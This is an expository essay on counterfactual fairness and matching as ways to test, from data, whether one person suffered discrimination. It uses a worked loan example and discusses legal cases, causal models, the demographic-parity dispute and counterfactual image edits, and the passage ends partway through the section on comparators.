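# Counterfactual fairness and matching: testing from data whether one person was discriminated against

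## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Counterfactual fairness and matching are two methods for testing, from recorded data, whether a decision discriminated against a particular person. For example, a woman who is denied a loan may ask whether the bank would have approved it if she were a man. Sex is the protected attribute here, meaning a trait that such decisions should not depend on; race is another. The outcome the same applicant would have received with a different attribute is a counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so both methods try to infer it. Counterfactual fairness relies on a model of how the attribute affects the applicant's other traits, while matching relies on the outcomes of similar people.

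Courts ask a similar question. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), a US federal appeals court held that the central question in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had remained the same. A white supervisor had fired Cathy Carson, who was white, and replaced her with another white worker. The district court thought her claim failed because of her replacement's race. The appeals court rejected that reasoning, but Carson still lost because she lacked evidence that race was the real reason. The court said that discrimination law protects persons, not classes. It gave the example of an employer that keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff, but keeps white workers if they rank in the top half. A black employee at the 60th percentile then loses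 a job that a white employee with the same ranking keeps, and hiring another black worker afterwards does not undo this.

### Why group rates do not settle it

The most readily available evidence of discrimination is usually a difference between groups. In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) discusses this case. Individual departments made the decisions, and each admitted men and women at roughly equal rates, but a greater share of the women applied to the most selective departments. So a rejected woman could not infer from the overall gap that her department would have admitted her if she had been a man.

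She could not infer the opposite either, because equal rates within a department are still averages over many applicants. Outside influences also affected which departments women chose. Loftus and colleagues point to socialisation, gender norms and a shortage of professional role models, and conclude that one can judge the outcome unfair even if the admissions committees were unbiased.

Equal overall rates are no more conclusive than unequal ones. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) mentions firms that apparently make sure to interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit, but take much less care to invite the best of them. Equal rates do not help a strong minority candidate who never got an interview.

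### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law recognises two ways a decision can discriminate. Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of the protected attribute. Section 13 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* defines it as treating someone less favourably than one "treats or would treat others", and the words "would treat" make the test counterfactual. Indirect discrimination, under section 19, involves a rule that applies to everyone but puts people who share the attribute, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage. The rule is discriminatory only if whoever applies it cannot justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

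The American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes the first as a matter of procedure and the second as a matter of outcome. The legal status of disparate impact in US lending is currently in dispute. In April 2026 the federal consumer finance regulator announced that it would stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). In October, two organisations sued over the regulator's changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

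The rejected applicant's question fits direct discrimination closely but indirect discrimination less well, because section 19 requires a disadvantage to the group as well as to the claimant.

### Treating similar people similarly

If group rates cannot speak for an individual, one might compare individuals with each other. This is the idea behind individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues defined as a mathematical condition. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the various decisions that person x faces, and let d(x, y) be a number between 0 and 1 saying how different persons x and y are for the task at hand. The decision procedure is fair if, for every pair of people,

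D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. For a yes-or-no decision on a loan, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two chances of approval. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

The condition limits how differently a lender may treat similar people, but it does not require the lender to treat dissimilar people differently, so a lender that gave everybody the same chance of approval would satisfy it. Subject to that limit, the lender may choose the procedure that minimizes its expected loss, and Dwork and colleagues show how to compute that procedure efficiently. The condition uses probabilities because a sharp cut-off jumps from certain refusal to certain approval. A bank with such a cut-off could satisfy the condition only if two applicants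 on either side of the line counted as maximally different, even if their salaries differed by a few pounds.

All of this presupposes the measure d, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagine a regulator imposing d or a civil rights organisation proposing it, with the measure public and open to revision. They also consider asking a panel of experts to rate pairs of people. They expect machine learning to help with pairs from the same group, but think that pairs from different groups, which are the ones a discrimination complaint is about, may require human insight and knowledge of the domain.

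Their remarks on affirmative action show why the choice of d matters. On one view, test scores and similar measures understate the potential of people who had unequal access to resources. The strongest members of a disadvantaged group then resemble the strongest members of the other group, rather than the people with the same recorded scores. Two people could build d differently, one on that view and the other on the raw scores. Both would treat similar people similarly, but they would disagree about who has suffered discrimination.

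Loftus and colleagues object that individual fairness replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair metric. The objection seems right, because so many traits vary with race or sex that a metric built from them can easily reintroduce discrimination. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) presents a learning algorithm that needs only a limited number of queries to the metric rather than the whole metric, but someone still has to answer those queries.

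### Potential outcomes

A different approach starts from the decision missing from the records. The protected attribute A is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, and the decision Y is 1 if it is favourable. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), which are the decisions she would receive as a member of the protected group and as a non-member. The effect of the attribute on her is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). If women are the protected group, the records contain Y(1) for a woman who applied for a job but can never contain Y(0), because nobody can rerun her application with her sex changed.

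*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates this with 24 imaginary job applicants, 12 women and 12 men. The employer hires five of each, so the two groups have the same hiring rate. Because the applicants are imaginary, the survey can also give the decision each would have received with the other sex, which no real dataset contains. The third woman on the list did not get a job but would have got one as a man, so the effect on her is 0 − 1 = −1. Two other women got jobs they would not have got as men, an effect of +1 each. For the remaining nine women, sex made no difference.

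Researchers mostly estimate averages of such effects, and the choice of average matters. The average effect on the protected group includes only protected people. In the example, it is the sum of the women's effects divided by the number of women, (2 − 1)/12, or 1/12 in the women's favour. The average effect among people with the same covariates (the other recorded traits, written X) includes both groups, but only people who share one covariate profile. The recorded covariate in the example is whether the job has flexible hours. Of the twelve people who applied for flexible jobs, four would get the job if they were women and three if they were men, so this average is also 1/12 in favour of women.

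The third woman is one of those twelve. She lost a job because she was a woman, although both averages suggest that being a woman helped slightly. An average over people who share her recorded traits is more specific to her than an average over all women, but it is still an average, and here its sign is the opposite of the effect on her.

### Causal models, confounders and mediators

Potential outcomes give a notation for the missing decision but don't describe how it would have come about, which a structural causal model does. The model consists of the observed variables, unobserved background factors U, and an equation for each observed variable that determines its value from its causes and U. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value. Loftus and colleagues treat a particular person as a particular setting of U. Her counterfactual is the result of keeping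 that setting, changing the attribute, and solving the remaining equations.

Makhlouf and colleagues regard the two frameworks as formally equivalent, but say the effect on one individual is hard to formalise in a structural causal model. That seems too strong, since Loftus and colleagues have a notation for the value that a variable would take for a person with background factors u under a given intervention. The individual effect is easy to write down this way, but it is hard to find out what a real person's u is.

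A causal model also separates two kinds of variable that can look alike in a table of data. A confounder is a common cause of the attribute and the decision. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine a system for firing teachers that people suspect of penalising those who start the year with weak classes, so class level is the protected attribute. The school's neighbourhood influences both the level of the class and the chance of dismissal. Overall, the system fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones, but in rich neighbourhoods it fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and only 6.75% of the others. The overall rates hide this gap because few teachers in rich neighbourhoods have weak classes. With neighbourhoods unchanged, the system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had weak classes and about 4.4% if they all had strong ones.

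A mediator is a trait that the attribute influences and that in turn influences the decision. The choice of department at Berkeley is a mediator if growing up as a girl affects what a person goes on to study. Adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion, but holding a mediator fixed removes part of the attribute's own effect, which may or may not be what the applicant wants. One cannot tell from the table alone whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, because that depends on the direction of influence, which has to be known from another source.

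Filling in missing decisions from other people's records requires further assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same covariates, the attribute is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Overlap means that people of both groups occur at each relevant covariate profile. An analyst can check the data for overlap, but unconfoundedness is harder to check because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed. A less obvious assumption is that the decision about one applicant does not depend on the decisions about the others, which a bank with a fixed sum to lend would violate.

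### Ana's loan

Suppose that salaries, in thousands, follow the equation

X = 40 + U − 5A,

with A = 1 for women and A = 0 for men. U collects everything apart from sex that moves a salary up or down, such as training, experience and luck. A woman therefore earns 5 less than a man with the same U. A bank approves a loan when X is at least 40 and looks at nothing else. Ana is a woman with a salary of 38, and the bank refuses her.

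Salary is a covariate in this example and also a mediator, because sex influences salary and salary determines whether the bank approves the loan. We observe Ana's potential outcome as a woman, but not her potential outcome as a man, which is whether the bank would have approved her loan had she been a man.

The bank's rule does not mention sex, but that does not settle the complaint, because the question leaves open what the man in the comparison earns. He could earn Ana's salary, 38, or the salary the equation gives a man with her training, experience and luck. The appeals court's condition that everything else remain the same does not help much, because it is unclear whether "everything else" includes a salary that depends on sex. A real case would be far harder than Ana's, because the complainant would not be given the equation.

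Proponents of counterfactual fairness would model a world where Ana's sex differs, and require that her prediction have the same distribution there as in the actual world. Proponents of matching would look for men who resemble her and see what the bank decided about them. Some researchers combine the two, using a causal model to work out which men to compare her with. Others reject the counterfactual framing because they doubt that sex or race is a cause that can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same.

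## The case for modelling the person's own counterfactual

If the equation for salaries is correct, we can use it to calculate what Ana would have earned as a man, and therefore what the bank would have decided. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of calculation into a general test in *Counterfactual Fairness*. The test applies to any predictor Ŷ, meaning any rule that turns a person's data into a prediction or a decision. Examples include the bank's rule of approving everyone who earns at least 40 and a neural network that scores job applicants.

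### The definition

A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for any person with covariates x and attribute value a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute can take.

P stands for probability. Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction that someone with background factors U would receive after an intervention that sets the attribute to a′, and Ŷ_{A←a}(U) is the prediction with the attribute at its actual value. The evidence about the person is to the right of each vertical bar and is the same on both sides. The evidence usually leaves U uncertain, so the probability takes into account all the values of U that fit the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

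On the right-hand side, the condition X = x uses the person's observed covariates only as evidence about U. When her attribute changes, every covariate that depends on it changes too, and the predictor receives the new values.

### Ana as a man

The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Abduction means inferring the background factors from the evidence. Ana is a woman who earns 38, so 38 = 40 + U − 5, which gives U = 3. Action means replacing the equation for the attribute with the new value, here A = 0. Prediction means solving the remaining equations with the same U, which gives X = 40 + 3 = 43. As a man, Ana would have earned 43, and the bank would have approved her loan.

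Her chance of approval is 0 as a woman and 1 as a man, so the bank's rule is not counterfactually fair. The calculation also distinguishes between women whom a group average would treat alike. A woman who earns 30 has U = −5 and would earn 35 as a man, so the bank would refuse her either way. The bank refuses a woman because of her sex only if she earns at least 35 but less than 40.

The bank could pass the test by approving everyone for whom X + 5A is at least 40. That is the same as requiring U to be at least 0, and it gives Ana her loan. Unlike the old rule, it uses sex openly. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but do not drive any more aggressively than others. Let X = αA + βU be the preference for red cars and Y = γU the accident rate, where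 U is aggressiveness. An insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car alone will overcharge that race. If it fits a linear regression to both colour and race, it gets

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU,

because the second term removes exactly the part of the preference that comes from race. Deleting the protected attribute from the data can thus make a fair predictor unfair.

A strict lending rule can pass the test. If the bank approved only people with U of at least 5, it would refuse Ana both as a woman and as a man, and the rule would be counterfactually fair. Ricardo Silva, who proposed the original definition with three co-authors, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that deciding by a coin flip would also be counterfactually fair. Ana has a valid complaint against the rule the bank actually used, but that does not entitle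 her to a loan under every fair rule.

There is also a difference between designing a predictor and investigating a past decision. Kusner and colleagues wrote mainly for designers. For assessing an existing decision process they describe another quantity, the probability of sufficiency:

P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) ≠ y | X = x, A = a, Ŷ = y).

This is the probability that the decision would have been different with a different attribute, given the person's data and the decision she actually received. For Ana it is 1. Conditioning on the decision adds nothing in her case, because her salary already determines it. But if a loan officer had also relied on an unrecorded impression from an interview, the refusal would be evidence about that impression, and an investigator should use it. A designer cannot use this evidence because the decision has not been made yet. Ana's question is an investigator's question,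 so this quantity fits it more closely than the better-known definition.

### Predictors that pass by construction

A variable is a descendant of A if a chain of causes leads from A to it. In Ana's example, salary is a descendant of sex, and U is not. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A.

To see why, take a variable W that is not a descendant of A, and fix the background factors at some value u. Changing the attribute replaces only the equation for A. The value of W depends only on u and on W's direct and indirect causes, which cannot include A because W would then be a descendant of A. W therefore has the same value before and after the change. This holds for every u, so it also holds when the evidence gives only a distribution over u. A function of several such variables therefore has the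 same distribution in both worlds, as the definition requires.

A rule can be counterfactually fair even if it uses sex or its descendants. The rule based on X + 5A uses sex and one of its descendants, but their influences cancel. Kusner and colleagues do not expect such cancellation in general, and recommend building predictors from non-descendants.

Let Y be the outcome the bank cares about, such as whether a borrower defaults. Kusner and colleagues imagine a prejudiced employer who rejects a qualified applicant because of her protected attribute, leaving her unable to repay a loan. The attribute is then a cause of default, so by the lemma a bank that predicted default perfectly would fail the test. They accept this uncomfortable result because they want predictions free of the effects of past injustice.

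One objection is that Ana would repay the loan from her actual salary of 38, not the 43 she would have earned as a man. Silva considers this problem, asking whether a lender helps a business owner by ignoring prejudice among the owner's customers when the risk of failure is real. He answers that a lender can still use the actual facts to screen out extreme cases, and that governments or charities could carry part of the cost of failure. That policy is reasonable, but in proposing it Silva concedes that a prediction that is fair in this sense may be a poor forecast. A bank might admit that Ana would have got the loan as a man and still defend its refusal as prudent, and the calculation does not settle whether that defence is right.

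### How much the analyst has to assume

In practice, an analyst does not know the salary equation and has to make assumptions. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption, each stronger than the last. At level 1, the analyst uses only recorded variables that are not descendants of the attribute. This requires knowing which variables qualify, but not the equations, and many problems have few such variables or none. At level 2, the analyst postulates an unrecorded variable, such as a student's knowledge, that influences the recorded ones with some randomness. The analyst can then use the data to estimate a probability distribution for each person's value of that variable. At level 3, the equations are fully deterministic. A common form is X = f(A) + e, where the error term e is the part of X that the attribute A does not account for. Subtracting f(A) from X recovers e exactly,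 as in Ana's case.

Their learning algorithm, FairLearning, takes a causal model and a set of training records:

1. For each person in the records, draw many values of U from the distribution that the model gives for someone with that person's covariates and attribute.
2. Replace the person's record with a set of copies, one for each drawn value.
3. Fit a predictor of Y to the enlarged dataset, using only U and any recorded non-descendants of A as inputs.
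4. For a new person, infer the distribution of U from the data and report the average prediction over it.

The attribute and its descendants help infer U in the first step, but the predictor never receives them directly. The predictor can be a logistic regression, a neural network or any other model that can be trained to minimize error.

If the causal model is wrong, an unfair predictor can pass as fair. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. In the first, race influences education, education influences salary, and salary influences what car a person buys. An analyst who wants to predict salary might mistakenly treat the car as a cause of salary. The car then appears to be a non-descendant of race, so level 1 allows it as an input, although race influences it through education and salary. In the second, race raises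 an education score by 1, but one racial group is so small in the data that the fitted model misses the effect. A predictor equal to the education score would then look fair, even though changing a person's race would move the prediction by 1. An analyst who overlooked the effect of sex on salary would clear Ana's bank through the same kind of mistake.

### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They set out to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, entrance exam score and earlier grade-point average. They believed that race and sex influence both the exam score and the grades, so no recorded variable qualified for level 1.

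Their level 2 model has an unrecorded variable K, for knowledge, which influences all three academic results. The equation for the first-year grade is

grade = w_K K + w_R R + w_S S + noise,

where R is race, S is sex and each w is a weight estimated from the data. The earlier grade average has a similar equation, and the exam score follows a Poisson distribution whose mean depends on the same three factors. K has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for everyone. For level 3 they predicted the exam score and the earlier grades from race and sex alone, and used what was left over as inputs for predicting the first-year grade.

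They trained the predictors on 80% of the students and measured the root mean squared error on the rest. A standard predictor with all the features had an error of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised it to 0.894. The predictor built on knowledge had an error of 0.929, about 6% higher than the standard predictor's, and the one built on leftovers had an error of 0.918, about 5% higher.

These errors measure distance from the grades students actually received, which Kusner and colleagues regard as biased. If they are, a predictor that removes the bias will match them less well. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) argues that, under plausible conditions, the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate possible in an unbiased population. Whether the extra 5 or 6% is a loss therefore depends on whether a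 school wants to forecast the grades students will get or the grades they would get without bias.

To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed their own level 2 model was true. They generated artificial students from it, once with the observed race and sex and once with one of them changed, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the standard predictor's predictions, and it had a smaller effect on the predictor that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the fitted model gave sex only a weak influence on exam scores and earlier grades.

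They anticipated the complaint that a method will look good on a model that obeys its assumptions. They replied that machine learning researchers normally test causal methods this way, to see how a method performs on limited data when its assumptions hold. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it means the study is no evidence about what any real applicant would have scored with a different race. The model assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every group, which the experiment does not test, and so attributes every systematic gap in scores to race and sex rather than to knowledge.

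A second illustration, using 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, shows how heavily an analysis can depend on a postulated variable. The police arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. Kusner and colleagues explained the records by race and a single unrecorded factor independent of race, which they labelled "Criminality". They wrote that they did not claim a solid theoretical basis for this model.

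### What proponents gain from individual counterfactuals

A counterfactual for each person requires more than averages do, but one reason to want it is that individual fairness needs a way to decide who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues left that decision to regulators or experts. A causal model offers a principled answer, which is that two people are alike if they have the same background factors. Ana's equal is then a man who earns 43. Kusner and colleagues note that a predictor which depends only on such factors treats people with equal factors equally and is also counterfactually fair. Somebody still has to use judgement to defend the model. But whether sex lowers salaries by 5 is a more concrete question than how far apart two applicants are, and evidence can bear on it.

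The other reason is that averages can hide harms to individuals. A weaker causal test would require only that the overall approval rate be the same whether everyone were a woman or everyone were a man. Kusner and colleagues object that a decision process could pass this test while strongly harming half the population and strongly favouring the other half. Loftus and colleagues give an extreme case in which U is 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half. Those with U = 1 get a favourable decision only if A = 1, and those with U = 0 get one only if A = 0. Half of the people with each value of A then get a favourable decision, so the average effect of the attribute is zero, even though every person would have received the opposite decision with the other attribute.

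This argument seems to show conclusively that a zero average doesn't prove that nobody suffered discrimination. It gives weaker support to the claim that a model can find the people who did. If the records contained only A and the decision, this process would look exactly like a lottery with even odds. We would need to know U, or something that reveals it, to tell the two apart.

### The dispute over demographic parity

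Counterfactual fairness is distinctive because it claims to assess fairness to an individual. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) challenge that claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For loans, this means equal approval rates. If they are right, a test of group rates would be enough to test for counterfactual fairness, and the earlier objections to group rates would apply to it as well.

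The first half of their argument is that counterfactual fairness implies parity. If a bank's rule is counterfactually fair, each woman has the same chance of approval as she would have as a man. Averaged over all women, this means their approval rate equals the rate they would have if they were all men. Now suppose U is also independent of sex, so that women as a group have the same mix of background factors as men. Then the rate women would have as men is the actual rate for men, so the two groups have equal rates.

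*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives the same result for Berkeley, assuming that nothing confounds sex and admission. Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men, so under that assumption its admissions were not counterfactually fair, even if each department treated men and women alike. This is because counterfactual fairness counts every influence of sex, including on which department a person applies to. People who regard that choice as the applicant's own can use a path-specific version, which lets them exempt particular routes of influence.

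In the second half of the argument, Rosenblatt and Witter construct a counterfactually fair predictor from any predictor that satisfies parity. They call the original predictor's output the latent variable and define a new predictor that returns this variable. Changing a person's attribute does not change the variable, so it does not change the new prediction.

Rosenblatt and Witter's construction looks like a trick. A bank could approve the better-paid half of women and the worse-paid half of men. The approval rates would be equal, but under Ana's equation nearly everybody would get the opposite decision as a member of the other sex, as in the extreme case of Loftus and colleagues. Under the construction, the bank's decisions would be labelled a background factor and counted as fair. Rosenblatt and Witter do say that they are free to choose the causal model, and they acknowledge an earlier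 proof that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once somebody has specified a model. But a complainant wants to know what would have happened under the model that describes how her salary came about, and she cannot learn that from a model invented to clear the bank.

In his reply, Silva accepts the first half for the simplest kind of causal model and rejects the second. He accuses Rosenblatt and Witter of treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. He also gives a counterexample that does not depend on an absurd rule, and it can be applied to Ana. Her equation assumes that her U would have been the same if she were a man. Suppose instead that a person has one set of background factors as a woman and another as a man, because different employers and contacts would have mattered. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, and their correlation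 is 0.5. The bank uses the corrected rule, approving everyone for whom X + 5A is at least 40. It still approves half of the women and half of the men, so it satisfies parity. Ana earns 3 more than the average woman and gets her loan. As a man, however, she would on average have earned only 1.5 more than the average man, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Her chance of approval would then have been about 67%, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

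The records would look the same whether the correlation was 0.5 or 1, since nobody has a salary both as a woman and as a man. With a correlation of 1, parity and counterfactual fairness agree in this example. Silva rightly concludes that parity gives counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, but Ana's definite answer of 43 also depends on an assumption of that kind.

### What the law school data add

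Rosenblatt and Witter also applied two much simpler methods to the law school data, neither of which needs a causal model. The first takes an ordinary prediction, measures how many standard deviations it lies above or below the mean of the student's own group, and gives the student the same standing in the whole population. The second does the same with ranks. Rosenblatt and Witter split students into four groups by race and sex and used a statistical test to check whether the predictions differed between the groups. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the groups did not really differ, so a tiny value is evidence against parity.

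| Predictor | Error | p-value of the parity test |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.881 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Without race and sex | 0.933 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Inferred knowledge (level 2) | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Leftovers (level 3) | 0.908 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Standing within group, by standard deviations | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Standing within group, by rank | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The simple methods satisfy parity by design, and they are more accurate than the predictor built on knowledge. The level 3 predictor fails parity badly, although it is supposed to be counterfactually fair. Such findings seem useful even if the causal model is wrong, though Silva calls them meaningless in that case. Kusner and colleagues pointed out that when their assumptions imply parity, a failure of parity refutes the assumptions. The level 3 model assumes that the leftovers are independent of race and sex, but Rosenblatt and Witter's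 test on the leftovers from exam scores gave a p-value of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The additive equations therefore probably don't fit these data, and some of the level 3 predictor's accuracy may come from information about race that the equations failed to remove.

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared how the predictors treat individuals, by ranking 40 randomly chosen Black men by predicted grade. The simple methods kept the standard predictor's order, while the predictors from the original study changed it. They consider this change a defect, since someone who does better than another member of the same group under unfair conditions should also do better under fair ones. Silva replies that we should expect predictors that use different information to rank people differently, especially here, where the recorded features predict grades poorly. He applied the rank method to the students' true grades and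 to ordinary predictions of them, and those two rankings also agreed only weakly.

Silva's reply explains the reshuffling but doesn't help an applicant much. At least two of the methods that disagree about her are arguably counterfactually fair, and which one she should believe depends on which causal model is right.

### Whether the test reaches the individual

Even with an agreed model, the definition of counterfactual fairness may not be fully individual, because it compares distributions of predictions, and two distributions can be equal when the predictions themselves differ. Silva attributes this objection to a 2022 survey by Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim. He grants that a predictor could add one source of random noise when A = 0 and another when A = 1, so that the two predictions for a person would differ even though their distributions matched. But he regards such cases as essentially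 useless, and the problem does not arise for predictors without added noise.

Another example from the same survey is harder to dismiss. Members of one sex produce one unit less than members of the other, and their employer pays them a one-unit bonus because of their sex. The two effects cancel, so changing a person's sex would not change their salary. Plecko and Bareinboim are dissatisfied with a test that finds nothing wrong here, since the employer openly pays by sex. Silva replies that he and his co-authors intended counterfactual fairness for building predictors, not for diagnosing existing outcomes. The reply is consistent with the original paper, but it limits what someone like Ana can learn from the definition. Finding that her sex had no total effect on her outcome would not show that her employer ignored it.

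More recent work makes the limits of the individual reading clearer. In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) extend counterfactual fairness from single predictions to ranges of plausible outcomes, such as a range for a student's test score. They define it for a person with a given value U = u, which is as individual as the model allows. They assume that U and A are independent, which they call standard in the field, and that the covariates and the attribute together determine U exactly, as in Ana's case.

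In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) construct a person's counterfactual without modelling the luck that affected them. In their main example, students' ability is independent of gender, and their coursework depends on ability, gender and luck, such as a distracting neighbour during homework. They assume that ability can be determined from the recorded data. To construct a student's counterfactual, they keep her ability, change her gender, and draw new coursework at random from what students of that ability and gender produce. They prove that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity at each level of ability, meaning that predictions for men and women of the same ability have the same distribution. Since ability is independent of gender, this implies parity overall, but it is much stricter than overall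 parity, which would allow approving able women and less able men in equal numbers. They use the result to correct existing predictors with optimal transport, a technique for aligning distributions.

This result partly supports both sides of the earlier dispute. Counterfactual fairness is stronger than demographic parity, as Silva argued, but under these assumptions it still compares groups, though much narrower ones. Opposite effects can still cancel out within a narrow group. Suppose that, among students of equal ability, a predictor gave high marks to women who were lucky with their homework and men who were unlucky, and low marks to the rest. If good and bad luck were equally common, men and women would have the same distribution of predictions, and the predictor would pass. Yet a lucky woman would have got a low mark as an equally lucky man. The method misses this because it gives her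 counterfactual self new luck. In Ana's equation, luck is part of U, so she keeps it in the counterfactual. How individual the test is therefore depends on how much about the person the analyst includes in the background factors.

### Edited photographs

All the counterfactuals so far come from equations. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) produced counterfactual images that people can inspect. They took test photographs from two face collections, CelebA and LFW, and used an image-editing model to change features related to sex, such as facial hair and jawline. This gave 720 edited pairs for CelebA and 632 for LFW. Five annotators then rejected pairs in which the edit had failed or had altered other features, leaving 230 pairs for CelebA and 144 for LFW. A second group of five judged that the edit had changed the person's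 apparent sex correctly in about 97% of the remaining CelebA pairs and 99% of the LFW pairs.

The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. Jung and colleagues measured counterfactual unfairness as the share of pairs in which the edit changed the classifier's answer. They measured group unfairness by equalised odds rather than demographic parity. This measure is the largest difference in how often the classifier gives a particular answer for men and women with the same true label.

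An ordinary classifier on CelebA gave different answers for the original and edited photographs in 10.3% of pairs, and its group disparity was 47.1 percentage points. Training it to treat the two photographs alike cut changed answers to 2.5% but raised the disparity to 51.0 points. On LFW, the same training cut changed answers from 18.1% to 9.2% and raised the disparity from 7.7 to 8.7 points. So the classifiers became fairer by the individual measure and slightly less fair by the group measure. Some of the individual gain may be an artefact, because the same editing model with the same instructions produced both the training and the test pairs, and a classifier could learn to ignore traces of the editing.

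Jung and colleagues attribute the disparity to features that correlate with sex but aren't caused by it, such as hair length. Editing the sex of the person in a photograph leaves hair length unchanged, so a classifier can rely on hair length and still give the same answer for both versions. When they edited hair length directly, the ordinary classifier changed its answer in 15.3% of cases and the one with counterfactual training in 20.4%. Removing sex as a clue during training had apparently made the classifier rely more on hair length. They then designed a method that also discourages reliance on such features, which reduced the group disparity on CelebA to 13.2 points, with 4.4% of answers changing when sex changed, but lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 93.1%.

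This does not contradict Rosenblatt and Witter's proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity, since the group measure is different and the proof assumes that background factors are independent of the attribute. That standard assumption fails here because hair length is treated as a background factor and is not independent of sex. A classifier could treat long-haired people worse, and most of them are women, yet give each woman the same answer when the editor changes her face but not her hair. Whether the unchanged answer shows that the classifier did not discriminate against her depends on whether she would have worn her hair long as a man, which Jung and colleagues had to decide before editing the photographs.

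## The case for comparing a person with similar people

Matching compares the bank's decision about Ana with its decisions about men who resemble her, so nobody has to work out what she would have earned as a man. Lawyers already gather evidence of discrimination in much the same way, which is a good part of the case for matching.

### Paired testers

In situation testing, investigators respond to a complaint by sending pairs of testers through the same decision process. Zhang and Wu (2017), in *Anti-discrimination learning*, give the example of a man and a woman who apply for the same job with equivalent education, experience and skills. Their CVs differ only in details and layout, so that the employer does not notice the duplication. If the employer treats one tester worse, that points to discrimination. Public equality bodies use such tests. Verhaegh (2024), in *Equinet Training Summary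 on Equality Bodies*, reports on Austrian tests for discrimination in renting and Belgian tests in housing and employment.

The other tester is a comparator, a person whose treatment indicates how the complainant would have been treated in the other group. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) regard pairing the complainant with a comparator as central to discrimination testing, and note that the comparator can be fictitious. European Union law allows for a fictitious comparator, because its directive on sex equality at work, like Britain's Equality Act, also covers treatment worse than another person would have received.

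A comparison can support a discrimination claim without proving the whole case. *Proving Discrimination in Sex Discrimination Cases* (Latraverse, 2026) explains that a claimant under this directive must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. Unequal treatment of people in comparable situations can supply those facts, and some national courts also accept evidence from situation testing, according to *Procedural issues in non-discrimination law* in the Handbook on European non-discrimination law.

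Courts have also had to decide who is comparable. In the Brunnhofer case of 2001, a bank employee complained that a male colleague at the same level received a higher pay supplement. The EU's Court of Justice held that the comparison should consider factors such as the nature of the work, the training required and the working conditions. It did not let the bank cite the quality of her work, because the bank had fixed the supplement when it hired him. An analyst who matches people from records should likewise leave out traits that emerged only after the decision.

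### The appeal of real comparators

Testers can only check decisions an organisation has yet to make, and the bank has already refused Ana. If the bank used a computer program with a fixed list of inputs, an auditor could enter her application twice, once as a woman and once as a man. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) calls this kind of check rather trivial when the auditor can see every input. But nobody can rerun a loan officer's judgement, and a complainant may have no access to the program. In such cases, the records of other applicants are the best substitute for testers.

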